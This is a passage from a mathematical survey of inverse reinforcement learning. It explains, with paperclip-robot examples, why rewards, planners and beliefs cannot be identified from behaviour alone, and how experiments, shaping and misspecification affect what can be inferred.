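| −1 | −100 | −2 | −101 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes, like every other policy |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |

The top three rewards differ only in their unit and zero point, although they look like mild interest, contentment and terror. The unit and zero point were also arbitrary in von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities. Amin and Singh prove that such differences don't change the optimal policies in any environment, and call this *representational* unidentifiability.

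A third, empty room creates a more serious ambiguity. A robot that always heads for the paperclips could have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for the paperclips, the human and the empty room, or 10, 9 and 0, or 2, 0 and 1. These reward functions would lead to different choices elsewhere, as the gambles at the fork showed for the first two. Amin and Singh call this *experimental* unidentifiability because another experiment could remove it.

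Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so Ng and Russell added a rule for choosing among them. The rule selects the reward function that maximises the margin by which the observed actions beat the alternatives, minus a penalty for large rewards. In the two-room example, with rewards limited to the range from −1 to 1, it assigns 1 to the paperclips and −1 to the human if the weight on the penalty is below 2, and zero to both if the weight is above 2. The robot's apparent dislike of the human in the first case comes from the rule, since the robot's behaviour fits a reward of 0 for the human just as well.

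### Additions that cancel

Many more reward functions fit the same behaviour if the reward can depend on the move from one state to the next. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that, for any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its *potential*, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ doesn't change which policies are optimal. Designers use this technique, called *reward shaping*, to give a learning system earlier feedback.

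To see why it works, we can add up the extra rewards along a history that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. After T steps only −Φ(s₀) and γᵀΦ(s_T) remain, and the latter shrinks to zero as T grows. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent starts, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The argument doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so it holds in any environment with the same discount.

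In the two rooms, let the original reward be 1 for each step that starts with the paperclips, and let Φ be zero for the human room.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped with Φ(P) = 2 | Shaped with Φ(P) = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay with the paperclips | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| leave the paperclips for the human | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| leave the human for the paperclips | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| stay with the human | 0 | 0 | 0 |

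Going left is optimal under all three reward functions, although they have little in common as descriptions of what the robot wants. The original rewards the robot for being near paperclips. With Φ(P) = 2, the robot gains reward by arriving and loses it by leaving. With Φ(P) = 4, it loses reward for every step it stays with the paperclips.

The agreement depends on the discount. If we raise it to 0.9 and keep the three sets of numbers, the robot in the last column would get 2 for going to the paperclips and then lose 9 by staying there, so it would do better to remain with the human. Under the other two rewards it would still go left.

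### An agent that sometimes takes the worse door

A strict maximiser takes the better door every time, whether it is slightly better or far better. Cao and colleagues study an agent whose choices also reflect how much better one action is. It maximises the discounted sum of its rewards plus λ times the *entropy* of its policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. Its best policy is

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ)

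Q(s, a) is the return, including the entropy bonus, from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. V(s) is the best achievable return from s. The agent takes every action with nonzero probability, and comes closer to always choosing an action with the highest Q(s, a) as λ gets smaller.

Q adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the states that might follow, and the policy does not reveal how much comes from each. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v on the states, exactly one reward function f(s, a) produces the observed policy and has v as its value function:

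f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over s′

T gives the transition probabilities. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. One number per state therefore remains unknown.

Suppose λ is 1, the discount is 0.5, and the robot takes the left door 80% of the time in both rooms. If we set v to zero, the reward is log 0.8 = −0.22 for the left door and log 0.2 = −1.61 for the right, so the robot likes the left door and doesn't care where it leads. If the reward instead depends only on the room, the paperclip room must be worth 2.77 more per step than the human room. Discounting halves this to 1.39, which gives odds of four to one for the left door. Both rewards fit the robot's behaviour perfectly. Cao and colleagues note that many methods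 for inferring rewards implicitly treat the value function as constant, and so assume that the agent cares only about the immediate reward.

The theorem also means that behaviour in one environment cannot refute the model, because any policy that gives every action a positive probability is optimal for some reward.

A second environment can distinguish the two robots. If we swap the doors so that the left one leads to the human, the robot that likes the left door still takes it 80% of the time, while the robot that likes the paperclip room takes the right door 80% of the time. The same swap distinguished the always-left robot from the paperclip-first robot at the fork. Raising the discount to 0.9 with the doors in their original positions also distinguishes them, since the first robot still goes left 80% of the time but the second now goes left 92% of the time.

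Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′) for all s and a

holds only when w or w̃ is constant. The symbols with tildes belong to the second environment. Each side is a change to the reward that would leave the policy in one environment unaltered, so the condition rules out any change, apart from a constant, that goes unnoticed in both. If a pair meets it, the two policies either fix the reward up to a constant or fit no reward at all. Watching the same environment twice does not meet it, and neither does a pair of environments in which the robot's actions never affect where it goes.

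With two environments, the model also becomes testable. Four probabilities describe the robot's behaviour in the rooms, but the reward has only three unknown numbers apart from the constant, so most combinations of policies would not fit any reward.

In a simulation with 10 states and 5 actions, Cao and colleagues first inferred a reward from the optimal policy for a discount of 0.95. The inferred reward reproduced the policy almost exactly but differed from the true reward. When they added the policy for a discount of 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant, with small numerical errors. They gave the algorithm the exact policies. An observer who has to estimate the probabilities from data needs environments that differ substantially, because when they are similar, a small error in a probability can cause a large error in the inferred reward. The observer also has to know λ,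 since doubling both λ and every reward leaves the policy unchanged.

One environment can be enough to identify the reward if we restrict what the reward may depend on. If we assume that it depends only on the room, the gap of 2.77 is the only one that fits, and we know the reward up to a constant. The assumption is also testable, because the doors lead to the same places from both rooms. A robot that went left 80% of the time in one room and 60% in the other could not have a reward that depends only on the room. A known deadline can also help if the reward stays the same over time. The agent's choices then change as the deadline approaches, much as they would under a different discount, and Cao and colleagues give conditions under which these changes identify the reward.

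### An experimenter who designs the environments

Amin and Singh show how much an experimenter could learn about a strict maximiser's reward function by freely choosing its environments. Their method has two stages, which we can illustrate with the room containing paperclips, the room containing a human and the empty room.

The experimenter first finds the best and worst rooms. To compare any two rooms, the experimenter sets up a choice in which one action keeps the robot where it is and the other moves it to the other room. If the robot stays in the room with the paperclips, the reward for that room, R(P), is at least as large as the reward for the other room, R(H). Since the experimenter sees what the robot would do in every state, one experiment can compare many pairs, and the winners go on to the next round as in a knockout tournament.

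The experimenter then measures how the robot values the rooms between the worst and the best. She does this with von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, which she sets up by changing where actions lead. In the human room, one action lets the robot stay for good. The other sends it permanently to the worst room with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. At some value of α, the robot switches from gambling to staying. Each trial halves the range that could contain this value, so seven trials locate it to within 0.01.

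With a thousand states, about 27 experiments would be enough: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and seven rounds of gambles to estimate the rewards of all the others at once. In general, the number grows with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. These experiments determine the reward up to its unit and zero point.

A table like the one for the robot at the fork would have a million rows if there were two branches and a thousand possible objects. The first stage is like reading a few of those rows and inferring the rest from the assumption that the robot maximises. The gambles are additional rows, which the robot's original table lacked because all its outcomes were certain. Neither stage would work for an arbitrary optimiser.

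The experimenter must therefore assume that the agent acts optimally in every new environment, knows where its actions lead there, and values each state the same across environments. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) list similar assumptions behind Amin and Singh's result and consider them unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

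Real experimenters also can't make a door lead anywhere they like. Amin and Singh consider one who can only build walls in a maze. An agent that takes the shortest path to a square x may want only x, or it may also like a square y that it passes on the way. The experimenter can find out which by moving the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y only 4. If the agent then goes to y and stays there, and its discount factor is 0.8, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ times as much as x, or about 21%.

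Amin and Singh choose the mazes with a greedy algorithm that always picks the one guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining reward functions. They prove that it eliminates nearly as many as the best possible strategy, with only slightly more experiments. They tested it on simulated grids of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had 0. The best method that used a single maze still misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5 on average.

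### One reward for the task and one for the person

Someone who drives to work, makes coffee and talks to colleagues has a different goal in each task, but always cares about staying healthy and not breaking the law. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this by splitting the reward into two parts. In each task the person maximises the return from θ + R, where R is the known reward for that task and θ is an unknown reward that stays the same across tasks. For a driver, R might reward parallel parking and θ might include courtesy. Without courtesy, the driver could park successfully but box in the neighbouring cars.

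This model uses both placements of preferences. R changes with the task and belongs to its description, while θ stays with the person and belongs in the optimiser:

ψ(E, R) = the policies that maximise the expected return from θ + R in environment E

We could add the two and call the sum the task's reward, but then we would no longer know which part to carry over to the next task.

The split also fixes the unit of θ. Suppose θ penalises the driver 0.3 for boxing someone in. A task reward of 0.5 for doing so would outweigh that penalty. If we doubled θ, the penalty would be 0.6 and the same reward would be too small. Because R provides a common scale, Amin and colleagues can show that two versions of θ lead to the same behaviour in all tasks only if they differ by a constant. Andreoni and Miller's token problems used a similar idea, with the price of giving as the scale.

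Measuring θ is easy if the observer can choose the tasks. In each task, the person can either stay in a state or leave for a reference state whose total reward is zero. Staying shows that θ(s) + R(s) is at least zero, so the observer can adjust R(s) to halve the range of possible values of θ(s) with each task. Each task tests all the states together, so the number of tasks depends only on the accuracy required.

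More often, the tasks come from elsewhere and the observer is an assistant that has to act on the person's behalf. Amin and colleagues let the assistant propose a policy for each task. If its return falls short of the best by more than ε, this counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates an optimal policy. The assistant keeps an ellipsoid that contains every version of θ still in the running, and acts as if the centre were correct. Each demonstration rules out the half of the ellipsoid on one side of a cut through the centre, and the assistant draws a new, smaller ellipsoid around what is left. The number of mistakes is at most

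2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

where d is the number of unknown components of θ, each between −1 and 1. With three rooms, one of them the reference, and ε = 0.1, that is 48 mistakes at most. The bound doesn't depend on how many tasks there are or who chooses them. Amin and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid mistakes altogether, since in the worst case their number must grow at least in proportion to d log(1/ε).

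The assistant may do well without ever learning θ. If the same task comes up every day, it can copy the first demonstration and make no further mistakes. Its estimate of θ is guaranteed to be accurate only when no possible task could cause another mistake, and an assistant that cannot choose its tasks may never reach that point.

All of this assumes that people value R as specified. If the driver cares only half as much about the parking reward as the model assumes, the observer will conclude that everything in θ matters twice as much as it does. In List's experiment, dictators took less when the money was earned, which is a reason to doubt that an experimenter can set someone's reward just by announcing a payment.

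### Ambiguities that matter in a new environment

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general criterion for when an ambiguity is harmless. It treats the data and the result we want to calculate as two functions of the reward. For example, the data could be the optimal policy in the rooms as they are, and the result could be the optimal policy after someone has moved the doors. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same result.

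One ambiguity in their catalogue arises when an action can lead to several states. *S′-redistribution* changes the rewards for those states but keeps their average the same. Suppose the left door in the human room jams half the time. A reward of 2 for getting through and 0 for failing has the same average as a reward of 1 either way, so the robot behaves the same under both. Once someone repairs the door, the first reward makes going left worth 2 and the second makes it worth 1. S′-redistribution also covers moves that are impossible in the observed environment, since their rewards could be anything without affecting behaviour there.

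For a strict maximiser, the different changes to a reward have the following effects.

| Change to the reward | Same optimal policies where observed? | With new transition probabilities? | With a new discount? |
|---|---|---|---|
| add a constant or multiply by a positive number | yes | yes | yes |
| shaping with a potential | yes | yes | not always |
| S′-redistribution | yes | not always | yes |
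| any other change that keeps the observed policies optimal | yes | not always | not always |

(Adding a constant is safe only if the agent can't end the process early. If it can, a large enough penalty per step would make it stop as soon as possible.)

An observer who wants to predict what the robot will do in a rebuilt house can therefore ignore shaping, but has to find out whether the robot values going through the door or ending up in the next room. Cao and colleagues let the reward depend only on the state and action, and Ng and Russell let it depend only on the state. Skalse and Abate let it depend on the next state too, and argue that the narrower definitions miss important structure.

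Letting the reward depend on the next state also limits what can be learned from a second environment. When Cao and colleagues identify a reward from two sets of transition probabilities, they assume that the reward f(s, a) is the same in both. If the reward may also depend on the next state, shaping cancels out in every environment with the same discount, so observing more of these environments would not reveal it, and it would not affect predictions about them. Changing the discount could reveal the shaping, and would also make it affect predictions.

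Recent work has concentrated on how much data these inferences need. Because shaping leaves many rewards compatible with the agent's behaviour, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one. It then bounds how accurately an observer can estimate that reward from a finite record of behaviour. A longer record brings the estimate closer to the selected reward, which may still differ from the one the agent is maximising.

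## Inferring preferences when planning ability and beliefs are also unknown

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent maximises its reward, perhaps with some random errors. But many human errors are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier. An observer who allows only for random errors cannot distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

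### Three explanations of the same table

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat the agent's way of planning as a second unknown. A *planner* p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. It contains all the agent's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R), so any pair (p, R) that produces π is compatible with the evidence.

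For the robot at the fork, the planner takes a utility function v and returns a complete nine-row table of choices. Suppose an observer has recorded every row of the paperclip-first robot's table. At least three kinds of robot would produce that table.

| Planner | Utility of paperclip, human, nothing | Why it goes left for a paperclip when a human is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| maximises v | 2, 1, 0 | 2 is more than 1 |
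| minimises v | −2, −1, 0 | −2 is less than −1 |
| follows the recorded table whatever v is | any numbers | the table lists "left" |

The second robot would most like to get nothing, and is as bad as possible at getting what it wants. Adding more corridors would not help distinguish the planners, since minimising −v always gives the same choices as maximising v, and the third planner's table could cover any new corridor too. The planners would act differently if given another utility function, but the robot has only one. An observer can therefore know the optimiser ψ completely and still not know what the robot wants.

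Counting the possible planners doesn't help identify the true ranking either. A planner assigns one of the 19,683 possible optimisers to each of the 13 rankings of the three objects. For each ranking, exactly 19,683¹² planners produce the observed table. If the observer initially considered all planners equally likely, the data would not change the probability of any ranking.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how this affects an assistant acting on someone's behalf. Whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. For example, at a fork where rewards lie between −1 and 1, either direction could earn 2 less than the other. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no policy can reduce it further.

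### Preferring the shortest explanation

When many theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, as Legg and Hutter did for environments. They argue in four steps that this does not help:

1. A short program can apply p to R and so produce the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself.
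2. Short programs can turn the policy into absurd pairs. One has a planner that always returns π and a reward of zero. Another has a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for doing what π does. A third reverses both signs in the second. All three are within a few bits of the shortest possible pair.
3. A short program can also reverse both signs in the correct pair. The result describes the person as failing to achieve the opposite of their real goals, and it is about as short as the correct description.
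4. A pair that people would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones, because it also specifies which of the person's actions are mistakes.

The first three steps are proofs that depend on an assumption about the programming language. Translating programs into another language changes their lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. A contrived language could represent the correct pair by the single digit 0. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a "reasonable" language, in which the operations in steps 2 and 3 take few bits. They rely on intuition for what counts as "few", and note that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem.

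They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting running time does not exclude the planner that always returns π, because that planner runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three absurd pairs, but not a mixture that uses one of these pairs in some situations and another in the rest.

The fourth step is a conjecture supported by evidence about human psychology. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to include the size of each such effect. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures and between people, and even change with the order of the questions. Nobody has found a simple rule for deriving preferences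 from behaviour, despite a very long search.

This evidence suggests that the reasonable pair is long and hard to find, but the conjecture requires it to be longer than the shortest program for the person's behaviour, which is presumably very long too. Suppose that shortest program applied a reasonable planner to a reasonable reward. The absurd pairs would then have to contain that program plus some extra bits. With a prior that halves a pair's probability for each additional bit, a difference of only 20 bits would favour the reasonable pair by about a million to one. Nobody knows whether the shortest program for human behaviour has this form, and the behaviour may come from many mechanisms that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward.

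The third step is harder to avoid. A program that minimises is about as short as one that maximises, so simplicity gives at most a weak reason for preferring v to −v. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics, where the choice between two theories with identical predictions makes no practical difference. An assistant choosing between v and −v, however, would bring the robot paperclips in one case and keep them away in the other.

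### Assumptions about rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot provide them. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes.

A modest assumption excludes the reversed robot but leaves more than one possible ranking. Ignoring left and right, three kinds of corridor offer two different objects. If we assume only that the robot gets the object it prefers in at least two of the three, three of the six strict rankings remain: paperclip–human–nothing, human–paperclip–nothing and paperclip–nothing–human. We would know that the robot does not rank "nothing" first, but not whether it prefers paperclips to humans.

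*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a stronger claim, that an agent's preferences are an interpretation we adopt and not a fact about the world. On this view, an AI that could predict people perfectly might conclude that they are fully rational, and it would not be wrong. A commenter, Veedrac, objected that people really do prefer a happy life to one of pure agony, and compared a reward function to a temperature scale. We can choose a scale on which hotter things get lower numbers, but some things are still hotter than others. The comparison shows that having several equally good descriptions of someone's preferences does not make the preferences subjective. However, Veedrac's evidence for these preferences is people's emotional states, and someone who observes only behaviour does not have that evidence.

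### Learning the planner from known goals

Shah and colleagues tested two other assumptions. One is that the observer knows what the agent wants in some tasks. Suppose we know that the robot wanted humans most on Monday, and it chose them whenever it could. This rules out a planner that minimises and one that always returns the paperclip-first table. If the robot plans the same way on both days, we can then use what we learned on Monday to interpret Tuesday's choices. Shah and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that people plan the same way in different tasks, because their biases may vary between tasks.

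The second assumption is that the agent is close to optimal. The observer starts with a neural network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts both the network and the inferred rewards to fit the agent's behaviour.

They tested both methods on simulated agents in random 14-by-14 mazes, where seven squares had rewards or penalties. Some agents planned only a few steps ahead, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type of agent also had a noisy version, which chose actions randomly but was more likely to choose better ones than worse ones. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations, and the first method was also given the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows what share of the maximum true reward someone would get by planning optimally for the inferred reward.

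| Method | Average of all 12 types | Optimal agent | Noisy version of the optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| network trained on optimal agents | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| network trained on noisy agents | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
| learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| start near optimal, then learn planner and rewards | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| learn both without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
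| use an exact planning program instead of a network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |

The method with no starting assumption comes close to the situation that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It was better than the others at predicting what the agents would do after the walls moved, so someone who judged the methods by their predictions would have picked it. For the optimal agent, it predicted 72.4% of the actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimal. But its inferred rewards were almost useless. They scored 2.6% for all twelve types of agent, which suggests that they had little to do with what the agents wanted.

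Shah and colleagues conclude that the errors of a neural network that only approximates planning outweigh the benefit of learning the agent's biases. Their results support this for the six agents without noise, including the biased ones, since the exact planning program did better for all of them than the planner learned from known rewards. But it did worse for five of the six noisy agents, and in some cases far worse. The experiments also included no human subjects, whose true rewards nobody could have checked.

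A bias can make preferences easier to infer if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who could reach one of two rewards by passing near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals the preference.

### Small errors in the assumed planner

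Any model of human planning will be wrong to some extent. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions two ways to reduce the error: adding more detail by hand and learning the model from data. How accurate the model needs to be depends on how badly the remaining error distorts the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distortion on a scale from 0 to 1. They first remove the parts of each reward that never affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping, and rescale what remains to the same length. The distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that an observer who assumes even a slightly wrong discount cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, except in worlds where actions have no effect.

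The two-room example shows why. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each move into the paperclip room and uses a discount of 0.91. It always takes the left door, towards the paperclips. An observer who assumes a discount of 0.9 might infer the following reward.

| Move | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| stay with the paperclips | 1 | −99 |
| leave the paperclips for the human | 0 | −1,000 |
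| leave the human for the paperclips | 1 | 901 |
| stay with the human | 0 | 0 |

The second column of numbers is the true reward plus shaping with a potential of 1,000 for the paperclip room. At the assumed discount of 0.9, staying with the paperclips forever is worth −99/0.1 = −990, while moving to the human and staying there is worth −1,000. The inferred reward therefore fits the robot's behaviour perfectly. But at the true discount of 0.91, staying with the paperclips is worth −99/0.09 = −1,100, and moving is still worth −1,000. An assistant that maximised the inferred reward with the correct discount would move the robot to the human and keep it there.

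Skalse and Abate prove the same for errors about where actions lead. Suppose a reward function gives 1,000 for getting through a door that sometimes jams and −1,000 for failing. If the door jams half the time, the two rewards cancel on average and have no effect on behaviour. If it actually jams 49% of the time, each attempt has an expected reward of 20.

They also show that small errors in the observed policy can be serious. A noisy robot whose reward is 0.01 higher for a paperclip than for a human, and which chooses the paperclip with odds of e^0.01, picks it 50.25% of the time. A robot with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. An observer would need tens of thousands of trials to tell them apart, although their rewards are at the maximum distance of 1. Because this distance ignores the strength of a preference, it overstates the problem for this robot, which barely cares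 which object it gets.

A wrong estimate of how noisy the agent is does no harm by this measure, because it changes only the size of the inferred rewards, not the ranking of policies.

These theorems rule out guarantees but do not measure how often the errors occur. An observer who assumed that the reward depends only on which room the robot is in would never infer the numbers in the last table. Skalse and Abate suggest such restrictions on the reward as a possible remedy, but point out that the true reward must satisfy them too.

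### Agents that are still learning

A beginner's behaviour may be a poor guide to what the beginner wants, but changes in it can be informative. Suppose a robot takes the left branch 20% of the time in its first week and 40% in its second. An observer who assumed noisy maximisation would conclude in both weeks that the robot prefers what is on the right, while one who assumed the robot was learning would conclude from the increase that it prefers what is on the left.

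To get a number from this change, we need a model of how the robot learns. Let it go left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and adjust θ each week in proportion to the effect on its expected utility:

change in θ = η × P(left) × P(right) × [v(left) − v(right)]

The learning rate η determines the size of each step. Going from 20% to 40% raises θ by 0.98, and P(left) × P(right) is 0.16 at the start, so η times the difference in utility is about 6.1. The model then predicts that the robot will go left about 74% of the time in the third week, which another observation can test. If the observer doesn't know η, the unit of utility remains unknown.

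*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi et al., 2020) uses this idea and treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as distance travelled or objects collected. Each expected change in the policy is then a linear function of the weights, so the observer can use least squares to find the weights that best fit a series of changes.

Jacq and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume instead that the agent evaluates its old policy π₁ and then gives more probability to the actions that scored well. In the notation used for noisy agents, where λ is the weight on entropy, the new policy π₂ is proportional to exp(Q₁(s, a)/λ), with Q₁ the value of an action if the agent follows π₁ afterwards. Solving for the reward gives, up to shaping,

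r(s, a) = λ log π₂(a | s) + γλ Σ T(s′ | s, a) D(s′), summed over s′

D(s′) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π₁ to π₂ in state s′, which measures how much the policy changed there. Once the agent stops learning, D is zero and the formula reduces to the one Cao and colleagues derived for an agent that already follows its best policy. The observer needs to see only two successive policies, and neither has to be good.

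Both methods still assume that the changes are improvements. A robot with utility −v that learned to get less and less of what it wanted would go through exactly the same policies.

### The same act with opposite wishes

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a full house with three kings. Bob can beat her only if he has four tens. The cards alone make this unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand.

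Perhaps Alice wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he will. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but Alice acts rationally in both cases because her beliefs about Bob's cards differ too.

If Alice were a program, we might look at her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that this works only if we know what the variables stand for. A variable named "P_win" might represent something else, and the brain has no labels. We could also watch Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards, since we would then know her beliefs.

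Beliefs and utilities can also trade off gradually. Suppose two robots do not know whether a workshop is open. The left branch yields one paperclip if the workshop is open, and the right branch yields k paperclips if the workshop is closed.

| | Robot that values paperclips more when the workshop is open | Robot that values them the same either way |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: open, closed | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 |
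| Utility of a paperclip: open, closed | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Expected utility of left | 1 | 2/3 |
| Expected utility of right | k/2 | k/3 |
| Goes right if k is above | 2 | 2 |

Each expected utility in the last column is two thirds of the one beside it, so the robots make the same choices in every such corridor. In general, choices stay the same if we multiply the probability of each state by any positive number, divide the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

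Giving both robots the same evidence doesn't help tell them apart. If they see a light that is three times as likely when the workshop is open as when it is closed, the first robot's odds go from 1:1 to 3:1 and the second's from 2:1 to 6:1. Both now switch at k = 6. Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state, which would exclude the first robot.

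An experimenter could separate them by opening or closing the workshop on the toss of a fair coin, if both robots know this. The first would still switch at k = 2, but the second would now switch at k = 1, so at k = 1.5 one would go left and the other right. Someone who has seen only their earlier choices could not predict which way either robot would go. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this kind of limit for agents whose choices follow from a model of the world, and derives bounds on what such an agent might do in a new environment, given its behaviour in the old ones.

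### Recovering beliefs when the goal is known

Inverse reinforcement learning fixes the agent's beliefs and looks for its reward. We can also fix the reward and look for the beliefs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, explains a theorem by Richens and Everitt using an agent that chooses between two treatments. A hidden variable determines which treatment works, and the agent is scored on whether it cures the patient. The experimenter sets the variable to 1 with probability α, tells the agent α, and gradually changes it.

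Suppose the first treatment can work only when the variable is 1 and the second only when it is 0. If the agent switches from the second to the first at α = 0.6, it must consider them equally good there, so

0.6 × (cure rate of the first) = 0.4 × (cure rate of the second)

The agent therefore behaves as if the second treatment is 1.5 times as effective when it can work. We can attribute that belief to the agent only if we know its goal, because an agent that believed the treatments were equally effective, but cared 1.5 times as much about the patients the second one helps, would switch at the same point.

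An experimenter who repeats this for many interventions can recover which variables affect each other and with what probabilities. The theorem covers almost all environments in which the agent's decision affects its score but not the other variables that determine the score. The agent must do well under every intervention, including those that hide some of its observations. If the agent is always optimal, the recovered model is exact for everything that influences the score. If it falls slightly short of optimal, the errors in the model are proportionally small.

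A thermostat would fail this test because, if someone connected its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it would cool a cold room further. Levine stresses that the theorem concerns the model implied by the agent's choices, and does not show whether or how the agent represents it.

In a companion result from 2025, Richens and colleagues allow actions to have consequences over many steps. If an agent can pursue enough different goals, its policy reveals the probability of each transition. The experimenter sets these goals. For example, a robot has to try a sticky door n times. Before it starts, it must choose between two aims, going left to aim for getting through at most k times or right to aim for more than k. If the door opens on 70% of tries and n is 100, a good planner goes right for small k and left for large k, and switches near k = 70.

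A less capable robot may choose badly when k is close to 70, but is more likely to choose correctly when one aim is clearly easier. The number of successes typically varies by about 4.6 in 100 tries (4.6%) and 46 in 10,000 (0.46%), so longer goals give more accurate estimates. According to Levine, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n even for agents that usually fail.

The robot also has to adopt the goal it is given. If it secretly prefers going left, it will switch at a lower k, and the experimenter will underestimate how often it expects the door to open. Levine, citing Armstrong and Mindermann, notes that nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour without further assumptions.

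### Goals written as predictions

The models so far represent beliefs as probabilities and preferences as utilities. *Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, represents both as probabilities. Levine describes an agent with a model of how hidden states z produce observations x and how its actions change those states. Exact beliefs are often impractical to compute, so the agent uses the best approximation from a simpler set of distributions. Its preferences are a second distribution, g, which gives high probability to the observations it wants.

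The *surprise* of an observation is minus the logarithm of its probability. The agent chooses the policy π with the lowest *expected free energy*:

F(π) = Σ E[−log g(x_t)] − Σ I(z_t; x_t), summed over time steps t

The first sum is the expected surprise of future observations, measured against what the agent wants. In the second sum, I is the information the agent expects each observation to provide about the hidden state.

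We translate the paperclip-first robot by raising e to the power of each utility, then dividing each result by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1.

| Observation | Utility | Probability under g | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| paperclip | 2 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| human | 1 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| nothing | 0 | 0.09 | 2.41 |

Each additional unit of utility reduces the surprise by one unit. Without the information term, minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected utility, and g is only another way of writing the utilities.

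This notation blurs the line between belief and desire, because forecasts and goals are both probability distributions. In Levine's example, a creature whose g puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. Someone who found the number 0.67 next to "paperclip" in the robot's memory could not tell whether the robot expected a paperclip or wanted one without seeing how the program uses the number. The program updates a forecast when new evidence arrives, but it keeps g fixed and uses it to choose the robot's policy. If the robot used its forecasts in place of g, it would look for the most predictable place, such as a dark, quiet room.

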